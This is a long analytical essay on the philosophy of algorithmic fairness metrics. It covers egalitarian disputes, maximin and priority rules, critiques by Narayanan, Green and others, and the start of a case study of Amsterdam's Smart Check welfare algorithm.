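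So Binns has not shown that theories of discrimination in general fail for algorithms, and the step to egalitarianism is weaker than it appears in the reconstruction. But his conclusion hardly needs that step, since he says it does not matter for his purposes whether unfairness by an algorithm counts as discrimination. The rival accounts do not supply a metric either. If the groups in the lending example were people with surnames from the two halves of the alphabet, the tables could stay the same but a refusal would hardly demean anyone, so a metric calculated from those tables cannot measure whether a refusal is demeaning. And anyone who measures discrimination by harm has to decide which harms count, and egalitarians disagree about that.

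### What egalitarians disagree about

Egalitarians have proposed several things that a society should equalise, including welfare, resources, and "capabilities", meaning what people are able to do. Elizabeth Anderson and others accept inequalities in all of these as long as citizens have equal political standing. Binns observes that a loan or an insurance premium mainly affects people's resources, while a ban from an online discussion affects their welfare or capabilities. Most work on fair machine learning assumes that everyone values a decision equally. That assumption may be reasonable for a refused loan, but not for a recommender system, whose users don't agree on how to rank the things it might show them.

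Binns also asks whether the same rule should apply everywhere. Michael Walzer argues in his theory of "spheres of justice" that different goods call for different principles. This would explain why a test for a job seems acceptable and a test for the right to vote does not, even if everyone is allowed to take both. Binns suggests that equal opportunity may be an appropriate metric for choosing job candidates or pricing insurance. For airport security he suggests equal impact, so that no group faces more searches than another even if the base rates differ. He takes this example from Hellman, who appeals to social solidarity. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* reports that Hellman would have travellers willingly wait longer.

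These two metrics differ less in the airport example than they seem to. Suppose 999 in 1,000 travellers in one group are harmless and 998 in 1,000 in another. If screeners wave through the same share of harmless travellers in each group, as equal opportunity requires, the overall search rates can differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. By contrast, a single threshold of estimated risk for everyone could lead to very unequal searches. Binns's general point holds better for lending or hiring, where base rates can be far apart.

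A third dispute is about choice and luck. Binns uses the luck egalitarian view to criticise COMPAS, whose score depended partly on whether defendants had family, friends or neighbours involved in crime. On that view, using such information is objectionable even if it doesn't correlate with race, because nobody chooses their family and many people cannot choose where they live.

Even when people choose freely, they may deserve protection from the consequences. Anderson objects that luck egalitarianism would not compensate people who give up paid work to care for relatives. Binns adds the case of someone who stays in a dangerous neighbourhood to improve it, and whose risk score rises as a result. Error rates cannot settle such complaints, because they do not show what information went into a score or how much control people had over it. The equal opportunity metric has the same limitation in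 lending, where it does not distinguish a borrower who defaults because of illness from one who gambled the money away.

The history of a disparity may matter too. Derek Parfit called egalitarianism "deontic" if it objects to how an inequality came about and not to the inequality itself. Binns illustrates this with Lippert-Rasmussen's argument about racial profiling. If profiling works in the United States, that may be because of what the white majority has done or failed to do, in which case the majority cannot simply cite the resulting statistics to justify the practice. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, Hellman makes the related argument that some policies with unequal effects are wrong because they add to an earlier injustice.

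For COMPAS, this would mean asking why Black and white defendants have different base rates. Binns admits that the answer alone would not determine which metric to use. But in the lending example, it would matter a great deal whether B's base rate of 50% came from the bank's own higher charges, other people's injustice or something harmless.

Finally, some inequalities do not involve distributing anything. A country with several official languages may owe each of them equal recognition, even if no individual speaker loses out. Binns sees a similar issue in language models that associate occupations with one sex, and in search results that represent some groups badly. Such cases may involve no applicant, decision or recorded outcome, and then one cannot calculate a true positive rate. Developers might instead aim for equal representation in a ranking, or give due weight to different moral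 outlooks when they train a program to moderate comments.

Binns finds equal opportunity appropriate in some settings, so he does not reject fairness metrics altogether. He objects to taking a metric from one setting and applying it in another without justification. He also warns that a proper assessment may need facts that are missing from the data, such as people's life experience and how far they were responsible for their situation. The phrase "moral proxy" is not Binns's, and it might suggest that a metric is only a poor substitute for moral judgement.

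### Individual and group fairness

In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2020) applies the same approach to another dispute. All the metrics discussed so far are measures of group fairness, which compares statistics between groups. Individual fairness, proposed by Dwork and colleagues, requires similar decisions for people who are similar in ways relevant to the task. The two seem to conflict when a bank, to equalise approval rates between men and women, refuses a man whose record is slightly better than that of a woman it accepts.

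Binns replies that the man's complaint depends on how the bank measures similarity. A college might conclude that adversity lowers the admissions test scores of applicants from a disadvantaged group by 100 points. It could then treat a score of 1,500 from that group as similar to 1,600 from another, and the supposed conflict would disappear. In Binns's lending example, women have a worse repayment record than men, partly because clerks gave men more time to pay and partly because more of the women were single parents with unpredictable expenses. A bank that considers this unjust can adjust the women's records before it compares individuals, or equalise approval rates between the groups.

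| What explains the gap between groups | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | Compare people's records as they are | Equal calibration |
| Unjust social structures | Adjust the records for group, then compare | Demographic parity |

Binns thinks the important conflict is between the rows of this table, not its columns. He compares the rows with two worldviews that Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian described in 2016. One is "what you see is what you get", meaning that the data measure people's real qualities accurately. The other is "we're all equal", meaning that differences between groups in the data come from structural bias.

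This makes the dispute much clearer, but the table is too simple to choose a metric from. A bank may think that half of the 25-point gap in base rates is unjust, which fits neither row. Binns mentions in a note that other worldviews are possible. A bank can also use calibrated scores without believing that a gap is harmless. It might want accurate estimates of risk and still apply a lower threshold to group B as redress. The label fits only if the bank then treats equal scores alike.

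Equal error rates are even harder to match to a single belief. Binns associates them with the belief that structures are unjust, but Heidari and colleagues derive them by treating the recorded outcome as a measure of what people deserve, which is close to the opposite belief. The warriors' test fits their reading, since it had equal error rates but did nothing about hunger.

Binns argues that an individually fair model still gives the same decision to everyone with the same features, even though some people defend individual fairness because they want every case judged on its own merits. Someone who insists on truly individual judgement should perhaps not use machine learning at all. Binns also questions whether the decision maker should have the power to make these assumptions for other people.

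### Whether one metric could bind everywhere

Binns's argument would be much weaker if fairness required satisfying the same metric in every setting. Calibration within groups is the most plausible candidate, because it is the only criterion that Hedden's coin example does not rule out. A defender of calibration could say that it makes a prediction fair, and that egalitarians are arguing about what to do with fair predictions.

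That would narrow Binns's conclusion without refuting it. Even with a perfectly calibrated score, the bank would still have to decide whom to approve, and the same disagreements would arise again when it set its thresholds.

Insurance is one of the settings where Binns thought equal opportunity might be appropriate. Baumann disagrees in a chapter written with Michele Loi. In insurance, equal error rates would have to mean something like equal average premiums across groups for people with the same claims. But in data on 678,013 French car policies, there was only about one claim for every ten years of cover. Most drivers therefore had no claims in a given year, and a year without a claim does not show that a driver is safe.

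Baumann and Loi prefer a form of calibration that requires average claims to be the same in every group among people who pay the same premium. A model that ignored the age of the car failed this test and overcharged owners of cars less than ten years old. Adding the car's age removed the systematic difference and made the predictions slightly more accurate.

Baumann and Loi assume that drivers owe each other protection against bad luck but need not subsidise riskier drivers. They accept that health insurance may be different, because the healthy may have moral reasons to help pay for people at greater risk. Binns's choice of metric for insurance may therefore be wrong, but Baumann and Loi choose theirs in the way he recommends, by asking what people owe each other in that setting.

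### The complaint that pluralism decides nothing

Binns shows that egalitarians disagree, but a bank still has to choose a metric. Leben addresses this problem by matching metrics to moral principles. People who think designers are mainly responsible for what they intend will judge a system by its predictions, using demographic or predictive parity. People who care most about those whom a system makes worse off will judge it by its mistakes. They will measure the share of innocent people who receive a punishment, or the share of deserving people who miss out on a benefit. Utilitarians will add up everyone's gains and losses, including the public's, and will not care about equality between groups for its own sake.

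Even people who take the same side in this dispute can disagree about whether a classifier is fair. Leben's libertarian principle, for example, allows a classifier to reproduce an existing inequality between groups but not to enlarge it. Leben first explains this in terms of gaps. In the lending example, the groups' base rates are 25 points apart and both error rates are 20 points apart, so the bank passes. But Leben's formula compares each group's share of the total, which for two groups amounts to comparing ratios. Good payers in group B are three times as likely to be refused as those in group A, while A's base rate is only one and a half times B's, so the bank fails.

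When asked whether a model is fair, Leben always asks which principle the questioner has in mind. He advises companies to adopt one principle and defend it consistently. This does not tell a company which principle is right, so the complaint against pluralism is partly justified. But the complaint is about how hard the choice is, and replacing the principles with a formula does not make it easier. It is more useful to break the choice into smaller questions that people can answer one at a time.

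### The assumptions inside a metric

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022), and a revised version is a chapter of Baumann's 2025 thesis. Anyone who uses a group metric first has to choose the groups. The metric then combines a measure of benefit, a view of who has an equal claim to that benefit, and a rule for distributing it. The rule is equality in every metric in the table.

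| Metric | What counts as the benefit | Whose benefits should be equal across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | A yes | Everyone's |
| Equal opportunity | A yes | People's with Y = 1 |
| Equalized odds | A yes | People's with the same Y |
| Predictive parity | Y = 1 | People's who got a yes |

To derive equal opportunity, let w₁₁ be the benefit to a repayer of getting a loan and w₀₁ the benefit, usually negative, of being refused one. The average benefit among a group's repayers is then

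w₀₁ + (w₁₁ − w₀₁) × TPR.

If w₁₁ and w₀₁ differ from each other but are the same for both groups, average benefits are equal exactly when the true positive rates are. A lender who relies on equal opportunity therefore assumes that a loan is worth the same to members of both groups. The lender also assumes that equality is worth having even if it helps nobody, and that only people who would repay have a claim, so that what happens to borrowers who default does not matter.

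Changing one of these assumptions can change the verdict. Suppose that a loan is worth 10 to any repayer, while a refusal costs a repayer 1 in group A but 5 in group B, where people have few other lenders. After the repair, both true positive rates are 75%, but the average benefit to repayers is 7.25 in A and only 6.25 in B. Equalising benefits would require the bank to approve about 82% of B's repayers, so the dispute about what to equalise affects how many of them should get loans.

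The scheme can also accommodate the dispute about luck, which affects who has an equal claim. It handles the history of a disparity less well. Baumann and colleagues require that group membership plausibly contribute to the inequality, but their formulas give the same result whether the cause was theft or coincidence. They acknowledge that the scheme cannot express Robert Nozick's entitlement theory, in which the justice of a distribution depends on how people came to hold what they have. Nor can it capture representation, because it always compares benefits to individuals.

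### Maximin, priority and sufficiency

Equality is only one possible rule for distributing benefits. Baumann and colleagues describe three others, all of which philosophers have defended:

- Maximin chooses the policy under which the worst-off group has the highest average benefit. John Rawls's difference principle is the best-known version.
- Priority chooses the policy with the highest total after multiplying the worst-off group's average by some number k greater than 1. Gains to the better-off group still count, but for less.
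- Sufficiency requires every group's average to reach a minimum t and allows any inequality above it. The minimum true positive rate that Mittelstadt and colleagues propose works in this way.

Their main example is a cancer drug with side effects that are more common in a minority group. A year of untreated cancer counts as −0.4, treatment without side effects as 0, and treatment with them as −0.8. A patient therefore gains on average only if the chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%, which is also the hospital's cut-off. To treat equal shares of both groups, the hospital would have to treat minority patients below the cut-off, leaving them worse off on average. This would violate maximin. But the result depends mostly on how benefit is measured, since demographic parity goes wrong as soon as it counts a harmful treatment as a good.

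The thesis also applies maximin to lending, with invented values. A loan counts as 10 if the borrower repays it and −5 if they default. Refusing an applicant counts as −1 if they would have repaid, on the assumption that another bank will lend to them, and 0 if they would have defaulted. The next table applies these values to the lending example, where the bank again earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default.

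| Policy | Average benefit to repayers, A / B | Average benefit to all applicants, A / B | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 8.90 / 6.70 | 6.18 / 2.85 | 510 |
| A's true positive rate lowered to 70% | 6.70 / 6.70 | 4.64 / 2.85 | 410 |
| B's true positive rate raised to 90% at random | 8.90 / 8.90 | 6.18 / 2.62 | −330 |
| Everyone approved | 10.00 / 10.00 | 6.25 / 2.50 | −1,200 |
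| Original decisions, plus loans to B's applicants with a score of 40% | 8.90 / 8.46 | 6.18 / 3.13 | 174 |

The policy that maximin supports depends on whose benefits count. If only repayers have a claim, as Baumann and his co-authors suppose, then under maximin the bank should approve everyone, because that is the only sure way to reach every repayer. If defaulters count too, approving everyone is the worst of these policies for group B. A loan then helps an applicant on average only if the chance of repaying is above 5/16, or about 31%, so the bank should lend to the 240 people in B with a score of 40% and refuse those with a score of 20%.

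The table also shows that maximin does not always prevent levelling down. Lowering A's true positive rate to 70% does not change B's average, so maximin ranks this policy equal to the original decisions. Priority does better here because it counts A's loss and so ranks the policy lower.

The three rules differ more clearly when money is short. Suppose the bank has scores and can make only the 1,470 loans it makes now, and all applicants' benefits count. Each loan to someone in B with a score of 40% adds 1.4 to B's total. The bank must take that loan from someone in A, which lowers A's total by 4.6 if that person's score is 60% and by 9.4 if it is 90%.

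| Rule | Loans moved from A to B |
|---|---|
| Maximin | 240 |
| Priority, with B's benefit counting double | 0 |
| Priority, with B's benefit counting four times | 90 |
| Sufficiency, with a minimum average of 2.5 | 0 |
| Sufficiency, with a minimum average of 3 | 129 |

Even after the bank moved all 240 loans, A would average 4.66 and B 3.13. The bank could make the averages equal by withdrawing about 195 more loans from people in A with a score of 90%, but no one in B would gain. Maximin does not require these withdrawals, but it does require the 240 transfers, even though A loses more than five times as much as B gains. Someone who finds this excessive has a reason to prefer priority or sufficiency, and then has to choose a value for k or t.

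These rules concern only what applicants get. Without the limit on loans, lending to the 240 people in B would cost the bank 336 of its 510 in profit. In their own test on German credit data, Baumann and his co-authors first discard any policy if another is better for either the bank or the worst-off group and no worse for the other. Most of the remaining policies would lose the bank money. They leave the choice among the profitable ones to negotiation between the bank and representatives of the applicants, and say that no principle in their framework settles it.

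## Whether a statistic of an algorithm can stand for fairness at all

Most of the proposals so far assume that some statistic would express what a bank owes its applicants if people agreed on the moral assumptions behind it. Narayanan (2025) disputes this in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* He argues that fairness belongs to the whole institution that makes a decision, so a model's error rates are the wrong kind of thing to examine. Narayanan wrote the field's textbook with Barocas and Hardt, and he now describes the work as a "half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment".

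### The institution around the model

A risk score affects people only when someone acts on it, and people act on the same score differently. When Kentucky gave its judges risk scores to use in setting bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, a disparity that an audit of the scores alone would not have found. In a 2018 study that Narayanan cites, Megan Stevenson traced the difference to judges in mostly white rural counties, who relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Within the same county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release.

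The same thing could happen in the lending example. Suppose the repaired model recommends approving 75% of the good payers in each group at both a rural and an urban branch. Rural loan officers follow every recommendation to approve, but urban officers follow only two in three. If 720 of A's 900 good payers and 200 of B's 600 apply at the rural branch, and the rest apply at the urban one, the bank approves 70% of A's good payers and 58% of B's. The bank fails equal opportunity by nearly 12 points, even though each branch treats the two groups alike and the model passes its audit.

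An auditor could avoid the mistake by measuring the bank's final decisions instead of the model's advice. This part of Narayanan's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to auditing a model in isolation than to using statistics. But the final figures would not show that one branch's caution was the cause, and the bank would need to know that to correct the problem.

### Wrongs done to everyone

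Narayanan's other main objection would remain even if measurement improved. He asks what we would think of COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial gap. Courts would still be using it to help decide whom to jail for crimes that have not happened. Some legal scholars consider this unjust in itself, because the state stops treating people as responsible agents who may choose not to offend. Narayanan does not take a side, but he points out that the question cannot come up if we only compare Black and white defendants.

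He also cites a survey in which Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. They concluded from the answers that detention is justified only for people who pose an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing tool can identify those people. If they are right, a version of COMPAS with equal error rates would still help to jail people wrongly in both groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel had assumed in their calculations about Broward County that society would accept detaining four people to prevent one violent crime, and no fairness metric tests that kind of assumption.

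Narayanan's second example is hiring software. Some products score applicants on recorded video interviews, or on how long they wait before popping a balloon in a computer game. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, no vendor has let independent researchers check whether the scores predict job performance. Journalists who tested one video tool, Retorio, found that the same recording scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the applicant's face. If such tools are what Narayanan calls "elaborate random number generators", they should do well in a bias audit, because choosing at random satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds.

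Applicants still have reason to object. Narayanan thinks it demeans people to make their prospects depend on performing for a machine. He adds that employers use these tools mostly to fill jobs in shops and call centres, and seldom to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. A metric calculated from one tool's decisions cannot show this unequal burden, because the tool rarely assesses the better-paid workers.

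The simplest case, from Fazelpour and Lipton's *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, is a judge who denies everyone parole without regard to the facts. The judge treats all groups equally but wrongs nearly every prisoner who deserved release. Philosophers call this kind of wrong non-comparative because one can identify it without looking at how anyone else fared.

A defender of metrics can reply that fairness is comparative, and that the judge is unjust rather than unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people use the words this way, and that American constitutional law makes a similar division. Its equal protection clause covers complaints about being treated worse than others, and its due process clause covers complaints about being treated worse than one should be. On this usage, Narayanan's examples show only that a fair system can be unjust. The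 name "fairness metric" would then be accurate, but a court deciding whether to use COMPAS would still need to address both kinds of complaint.

Due process also matters when a decision is mistaken. Governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud based on flawed data, with no opportunity to appeal. One such scandal led the Dutch cabinet to resign in 2021. Narayanan observes that institutions have been more willing to fix a statistical gap than to provide appeals. Appeals require staff, and institutions often automate decisions to reduce staff.

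### Disputes that belong to politics

In 2016 an investigation found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the neighbourhoods for cost and efficiency. Narayanan considers the outcome unjust because it perpetuates old inequalities, but he doubts that scholars can settle how much of the country's past injustice a retailer has to correct. A metric can be written to fit almost any answer. He thinks the answer has to come from public debate, and that people will fiercely resist a criterion they dislike, however good the philosophy behind it.

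Narayanan supports this with Charles Lindblom's 1959 argument that administrators cannot rank their values in the abstract and then look for the policy that serves those values best. They discover how much they care about speed relative to accuracy, for example, by choosing between particular policies. A bank that adopts a metric before seeing its effects has to rank its values in the abstract, which Lindblom thought impossible. It might have favoured raising group B's true positive rate to 90% until it saw that this meant 320 more bad loans.

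The appeal to politics is a less convincing reason to set metrics aside. The public could debate Amazon's delivery areas only because somebody had compared the shares of Black and white residents living in them, which is close to a test of demographic parity. Majority opinion also doesn't reliably protect minorities, which is partly why anti-discrimination law exists. Ben Green, who also wants the public to make these choices, adds that disadvantaged communities need a significant voice in them.

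### Green's way round the theorems

Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* is about what an institution should do once it looks beyond the model. He calls the usual approach "formal algorithmic fairness" because, like formal equality of opportunity, it considers only the moment of decision. Faced with the conflict between metrics, some of its followers choose calibration or predictive parity and accept unequal error rates as the natural result of unequal risks. Others treat the metrics as competing goals and calculate how much of one to give up for another.

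Green objects that the ideal outcome of either would still be unjust. A perfect predictor of reoffending would end the conflict between the metrics, but on ProPublica's counts for Broward County it would rate 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants as high-risk. Green attributes such gaps to past and present discrimination, which has left more Black Americans in conditions that lead to crime. Jailing people based on these predictions would then punish them for an earlier injustice against them. The example has the same structure as Williams's warrior society, except that the state imposes a burden instead of withholding a prize.

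Green's "substantive algorithmic fairness" starts with two questions. Does the difference between the groups reflect a social hierarchy, and does the decision make that hierarchy worse? If the answer to both is no, *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* recommends the ordinary metrics. Otherwise it proposes two kinds of reform. A "relational" reform reduces the difference before anyone makes a decision, for example through better schools and housing. A "structural" reform reduces the harm that follows from an unfavourable decision. Several American jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and Green reports that they observed no increase in reoffending. Algorithms can support such reforms, for instance by helping to clear old criminal records, but they may also be unnecessary.

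These reforms avoid the incompatibility theorems in different ways. The theorems require unequal base rates, so a relational reform could remove the conflict by making the rates equal. In the version of the lending example where the bank overcharges group B, 120 of B's 600 defaulters would repay if the bank charged both groups the same. B's base rate would rise from 50% to 60%, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 25 points to 15, but the conflict would remain until the gap closed. Even then, the bank's own score might fail one of the tests, as Hedden's calibrated coin predictions did with equal base rates.

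A structural reform does not change the mathematics. If the bank offered a smaller loan to everyone it refused, a good payer in group B would still be more likely to be turned down for the full amount, but would lose less as a result. Green's "escape" therefore mostly makes the conflict matter less. That is worth having, and a government can pursue it on a large scale, but a judge with a bail hearing tomorrow still has to decide based on the risks and jails that exist now.

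Green concedes that the approach does not produce a precise plan. People disagree about which inequalities are unjust, and he expects defenders of the formal approach to answer no to both of his questions even about pretrial detention. So the moral disagreement that Binns described would arise again at the first step.

### Measuring the distance from an ideal world

Fazelpour and Lipton explain why fairness metrics are narrow by comparing them with ideal theory in political philosophy. An ideal theorist describes a perfectly just society, identifies where the actual one differs from it, and supports whatever reduces the difference. Researchers who use a fairness metric do this on a small scale when they take some equality between groups as the ideal, measure the gap, and adjust the model until it closes. Elizabeth Anderson and other critics of ideal theory prefer to begin with an actual complaint,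 find out what caused it, and ask who is able and obliged to act.

Leaving out causes matters because the usual metrics give the same result whichever group a gap favors. If the bank instead approved 90% of group B's good payers and 70% of group A's, the gap in true positive rates would still be 20 points. Fazelpour and Lipton give a real example from American universities. Compared with white students, Asian students are overrepresented despite a history of discrimination against them, while Black students are underrepresented because of such a history. Both differences violate demographic parity, but they hardly call for the same remedy.

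Closing a gap without knowing its cause can also hurt the people the metric is meant to protect. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an experiment with admissions data from a graduate programme in computer science. The researchers trained a model to admit men and women at equal rates without letting it use gender. The model reached parity by favouring applicants in subfields that attract more women, such as human-computer interaction, and marking down applicants in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. This put women who wanted to work in machine learning, where they were scarcest, at a disadvantage. If a university used such a model, women would have a reason to avoid fields dominated by men.

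Fazelpour and Lipton also read the incompatibility theorems as showing that nobody can remove every disparity at once by changing decisions alone. A bank controls its decisions, but not who belongs to which group or, for the most part, who repays. This claim is weaker than Green's and follows more directly from the proofs. Neither it nor error rates can settle which disparities a particular bank is responsible for. If discrimination in schools leads to worse jobs and worse jobs lead to more defaults, the table of approvals and refusals looks the same whoever was at fault.

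### Whether race or sex can be a variable

Every metric in this field needs a data column that records each person's group. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues that researchers have hardly asked what such a column represents. It mainly criticizes causal methods, which try to separate the effect of race or sex from the effects of everything that goes with it.

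A standard example comes from Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of the men who applied for graduate study got in but only 35% of the women. The gap disappeared within departments, because more women applied to departments that were hard to enter. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws this as a diagram in which sex influences the choice of department, and both sex and department influence admission. To find out whether Berkeley discriminated, one holds the department fixed and measures the remaining direct effect of sex. The calculation assumes modularity, which means that each arrow in the diagram stands for a separate mechanism that could be changed without changing the others.

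Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that modularity holds for social categories, and use religion to explain why. An individual Catholic may reject papal infallibility, but if the whole Church dropped the doctrine, being Catholic would mean something different, because the doctrine is part of Catholicism rather than an effect of it. They think sex works the same way. The view of mathematics as a subject for men is part of what it means, socially, to be a man or a woman. Someone who imagines men and women choosing mathematics equally often has therefore changed what sex is, and can no longer assume that it would affect admissions as it does now.

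Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also argue about why discrimination is wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but the rejection lacks the special wrongness of sex discrimination because earlobes make no difference to how people live. It would start to have that wrongness if society also steered people with attached earlobes away from certain subjects and careers. So the remaining direct effect is objectionable because of the wider pattern that the causal method holds fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not conclude that every decision influenced by sex is wrong. They want researchers to set out what makes up a category such as sex before anyone debates which ways of acting on it are unfair.

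This is a serious difficulty for counterfactual fairness, which depends on how the bank would have treated the same person as a member of another group. It affects equal opportunity less, because comparing true positive rates does not require imagining anyone's race or sex changed. But the metric treats people who repay as alike across groups. If being overcharged is part of what it means to belong to group B, a comparison limited to people who managed to repay leaves out some of the group's disadvantage.

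The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes two conclusions. The modest one is that anyone who relies on a metric comparing groups defined by a label in the data should state and defend the view of race or sex behind it. The Berkeley example gives good reason to accept this. The stronger conclusion is that we can learn nothing about fairness between real social groups from equality between the labeled groups. That goes too far, because Obermeyer and colleagues relied on recorded race when they exposed the flaw in the hospital program.

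Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends causal tests against an earlier version of the argument in Kohler-Hausmann's 2018 article *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. His main example is an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés under names that people associate with Black or white Americans, and counted the replies. They changed a signal of race rather than race itself, and the change was informative because names outside the experiment are a fairly reliable guide to race. Similarly, one can test whether authenticity affects a painting's price by telling buyers that an original is a forgery, even though nobody can turn a forgery into an original. Authenticity is a social construct in the sense that society decides what it is worth, yet it is more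 than the signs by which buyers recognise it. Weinberger thinks that race can also be socially constructed and still allow such tests.

Weinberger admits that these tests work only when researchers can isolate the signals. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, each copying the original words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton, partly because he smiled so much. But people react to a smile differently depending on who is smiling, so a proper test would have to adjust the smiles too, and then perhaps everything else. Weinberger accepts that when the list of signals has no clear end, the claim of discrimination has no clear causal meaning. His method also cannot separate race from class.

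The two sides are closer than they first appear. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* accepts that researchers can test for discrimination if they start from theories of what race is and what fair treatment is. Weinberger likewise says that holding qualifications fixed in a hiring test depends on the moral judgement that employers may consider them. He also gives a practical reason for keeping the tests. If nobody could tell changing a person's race from changing everything about them, the law could not distinguish racial discrimination from an employer's simple dislike of a candidate.

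An algorithm can be on either side of Weinberger's distinction. If a credit model has a dozen input fields, an auditor can list them and change them one at a time. But if a model uses a browsing history or a free-text résumé, almost anything in it might be a signal.

### Metrics as diagnostics

Hardt and colleagues treated unequal error rates only as a reason to investigate, since their two scenarios had shown that neither passing nor failing the test settles whether a predictor is fair. The textbook takes a similar position. In Narayanan's summary, it treats equal error rates as a meaningful measure, but all fairness metrics as diagnostics at best, not constraints to satisfy. This is in tension with the repair in the 2016 paper, which uses the criterion as a constraint. Many later researchers adopted the repair and paid less attention to the warning.

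The charge of category error does not apply to using a metric as a diagnostic. An auditor who finds that a bank refuses 30% of the good payers in one group and 10% in another, and asks why, has not confused the numbers with fairness. Even Narayanan wants researchers to measure more things, such as what appeals cost, or whether money spent on predicting who most needs welfare would do more good if it paid for more people to receive it.

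A diagnostic can still be a poor one. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes how the usual comparison of a single figure with a fixed threshold produces false alarms in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones. Suppose a bank gives every good payer a 90% chance of approval, and one group has only six good payers. About one time in nine, the bank will approve four or fewer of them, and the group will fail the four-fifths rule by chance. A bank that approves 90% of good payers in one large group and 75% in another passes the rule, even though the gap means 15,000 additional refusals if the second group has 100,000 good payers. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that account for group size and indicate when a group is too small for any conclusion.

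Ferrara also warns that a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel out and approval rates match. The proposed check trains a second model to guess people's group from how much each feature contributed to their result. If the second model does better than chance, the first is treating the groups differently. But this check would also flag the lender in Scenario II, who looks only at wealth, because wealth differs between the groups, so its result, too, is a reason to investigate.

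The more serious risk is that people stop investigating once a system passes. Fazelpour and Lipton observed in 2020 that companies could carry on as before, choose a metric their product satisfied, and present the result as a certificate. The hiring firm pymetrics advertised its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on demographic parity alone. Fazelpour and Lipton partly blame researchers, who often called such metrics definitions of fairness and the models that satisfied them fair. When an audit rewards companies for passing, the diagnostic becomes a constraint to satisfy, whatever its inventors intended. A company then has a reason to close the gap in the cheapest way, which in the lending example meant refusing more of group A's good payers.

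### What measuring disparities has achieved

Narayanan argues that the movement for algorithmic fairness has done little to prevent harm, and names only a few cases in which finding a disparity led to a fix. Amazon abandoned a résumé-screening program after discovering that it was biased by gender. Police in Durham, England, changed a risk-assessment tool because of concerns that it singled out people from poorer neighbourhoods. Meta changed the system that chooses who sees its advertisements. Narayanan credits these results to public scrutiny and the threat of legal action, and considers that pressure a real achievement of the movement.

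Meta's repair to its delivery of housing advertisements followed a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, and its effects depended heavily on what the parties agreed to measure. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana and colleagues criticise the terms for counting how often an advertisement appears rather than how many people see it. A thousand men who see an advertisement once and 250 women who see it four times would count as equal. The terms also let Meta apply its new system only to small advertisers. Imana and colleagues tested an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost to advertisers, so the smaller audiences that came with Meta's repair were avoidable. The settlement narrowed the gap it measured but gave Meta no incentive to look for a better method.

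Hiring audits have a worse record. They have become standard in the industry without establishing whether the tools work, and Narayanan thinks vendors have gained good publicity from them while avoiding that question. The claim that bias audits actively delay deeper reform is difficult to test, as he admits. His list of successes is not a systematic count either, because a company that quietly fixes a gap before releasing a product will not appear in the news.

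The best evidence for diagnostics is the hospital program that predicted spending instead of illness, a case Narayanan does not include among his repairs. Obermeyer and colleagues looked for the cause of the disparity rather than asking for equal error rates, and changing what the program predicted removed most of the disparity.

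## Amsterdam's welfare check, built to spread wrongful investigations equally

Amsterdam used a fairness metric to help decide whether to adopt a welfare algorithm. From 2019 the welfare department developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which new benefit applications to investigate. Its developers knew that the project would end if they found bias they could not correct. After a public records request, the city gave journalists Smart Check's code, several versions of the model and test results for different groups. The journalists describe the project in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and explain their calculations in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

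### What the model was for

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads every welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the first reading, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it did investigate. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main purpose was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

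In the national child care benefits scandal, the government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or children of migrants. Smart Check therefore did not use gender, nationality or age, and its developers tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. It used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations to find which characteristics went with applications that had deserved a closer look, and it flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

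### Which statistic the city chose

The city decided to equalise what Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. The false positive rate divides the same number by only those people whose applications needed no investigation. So

false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group with nothing to investigate.

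A false positive here, as in COMPAS, corresponds to refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it, so equalising the false positive rate would have satisfied equal opportunity. The city used a different metric, as the figures for its first model show.

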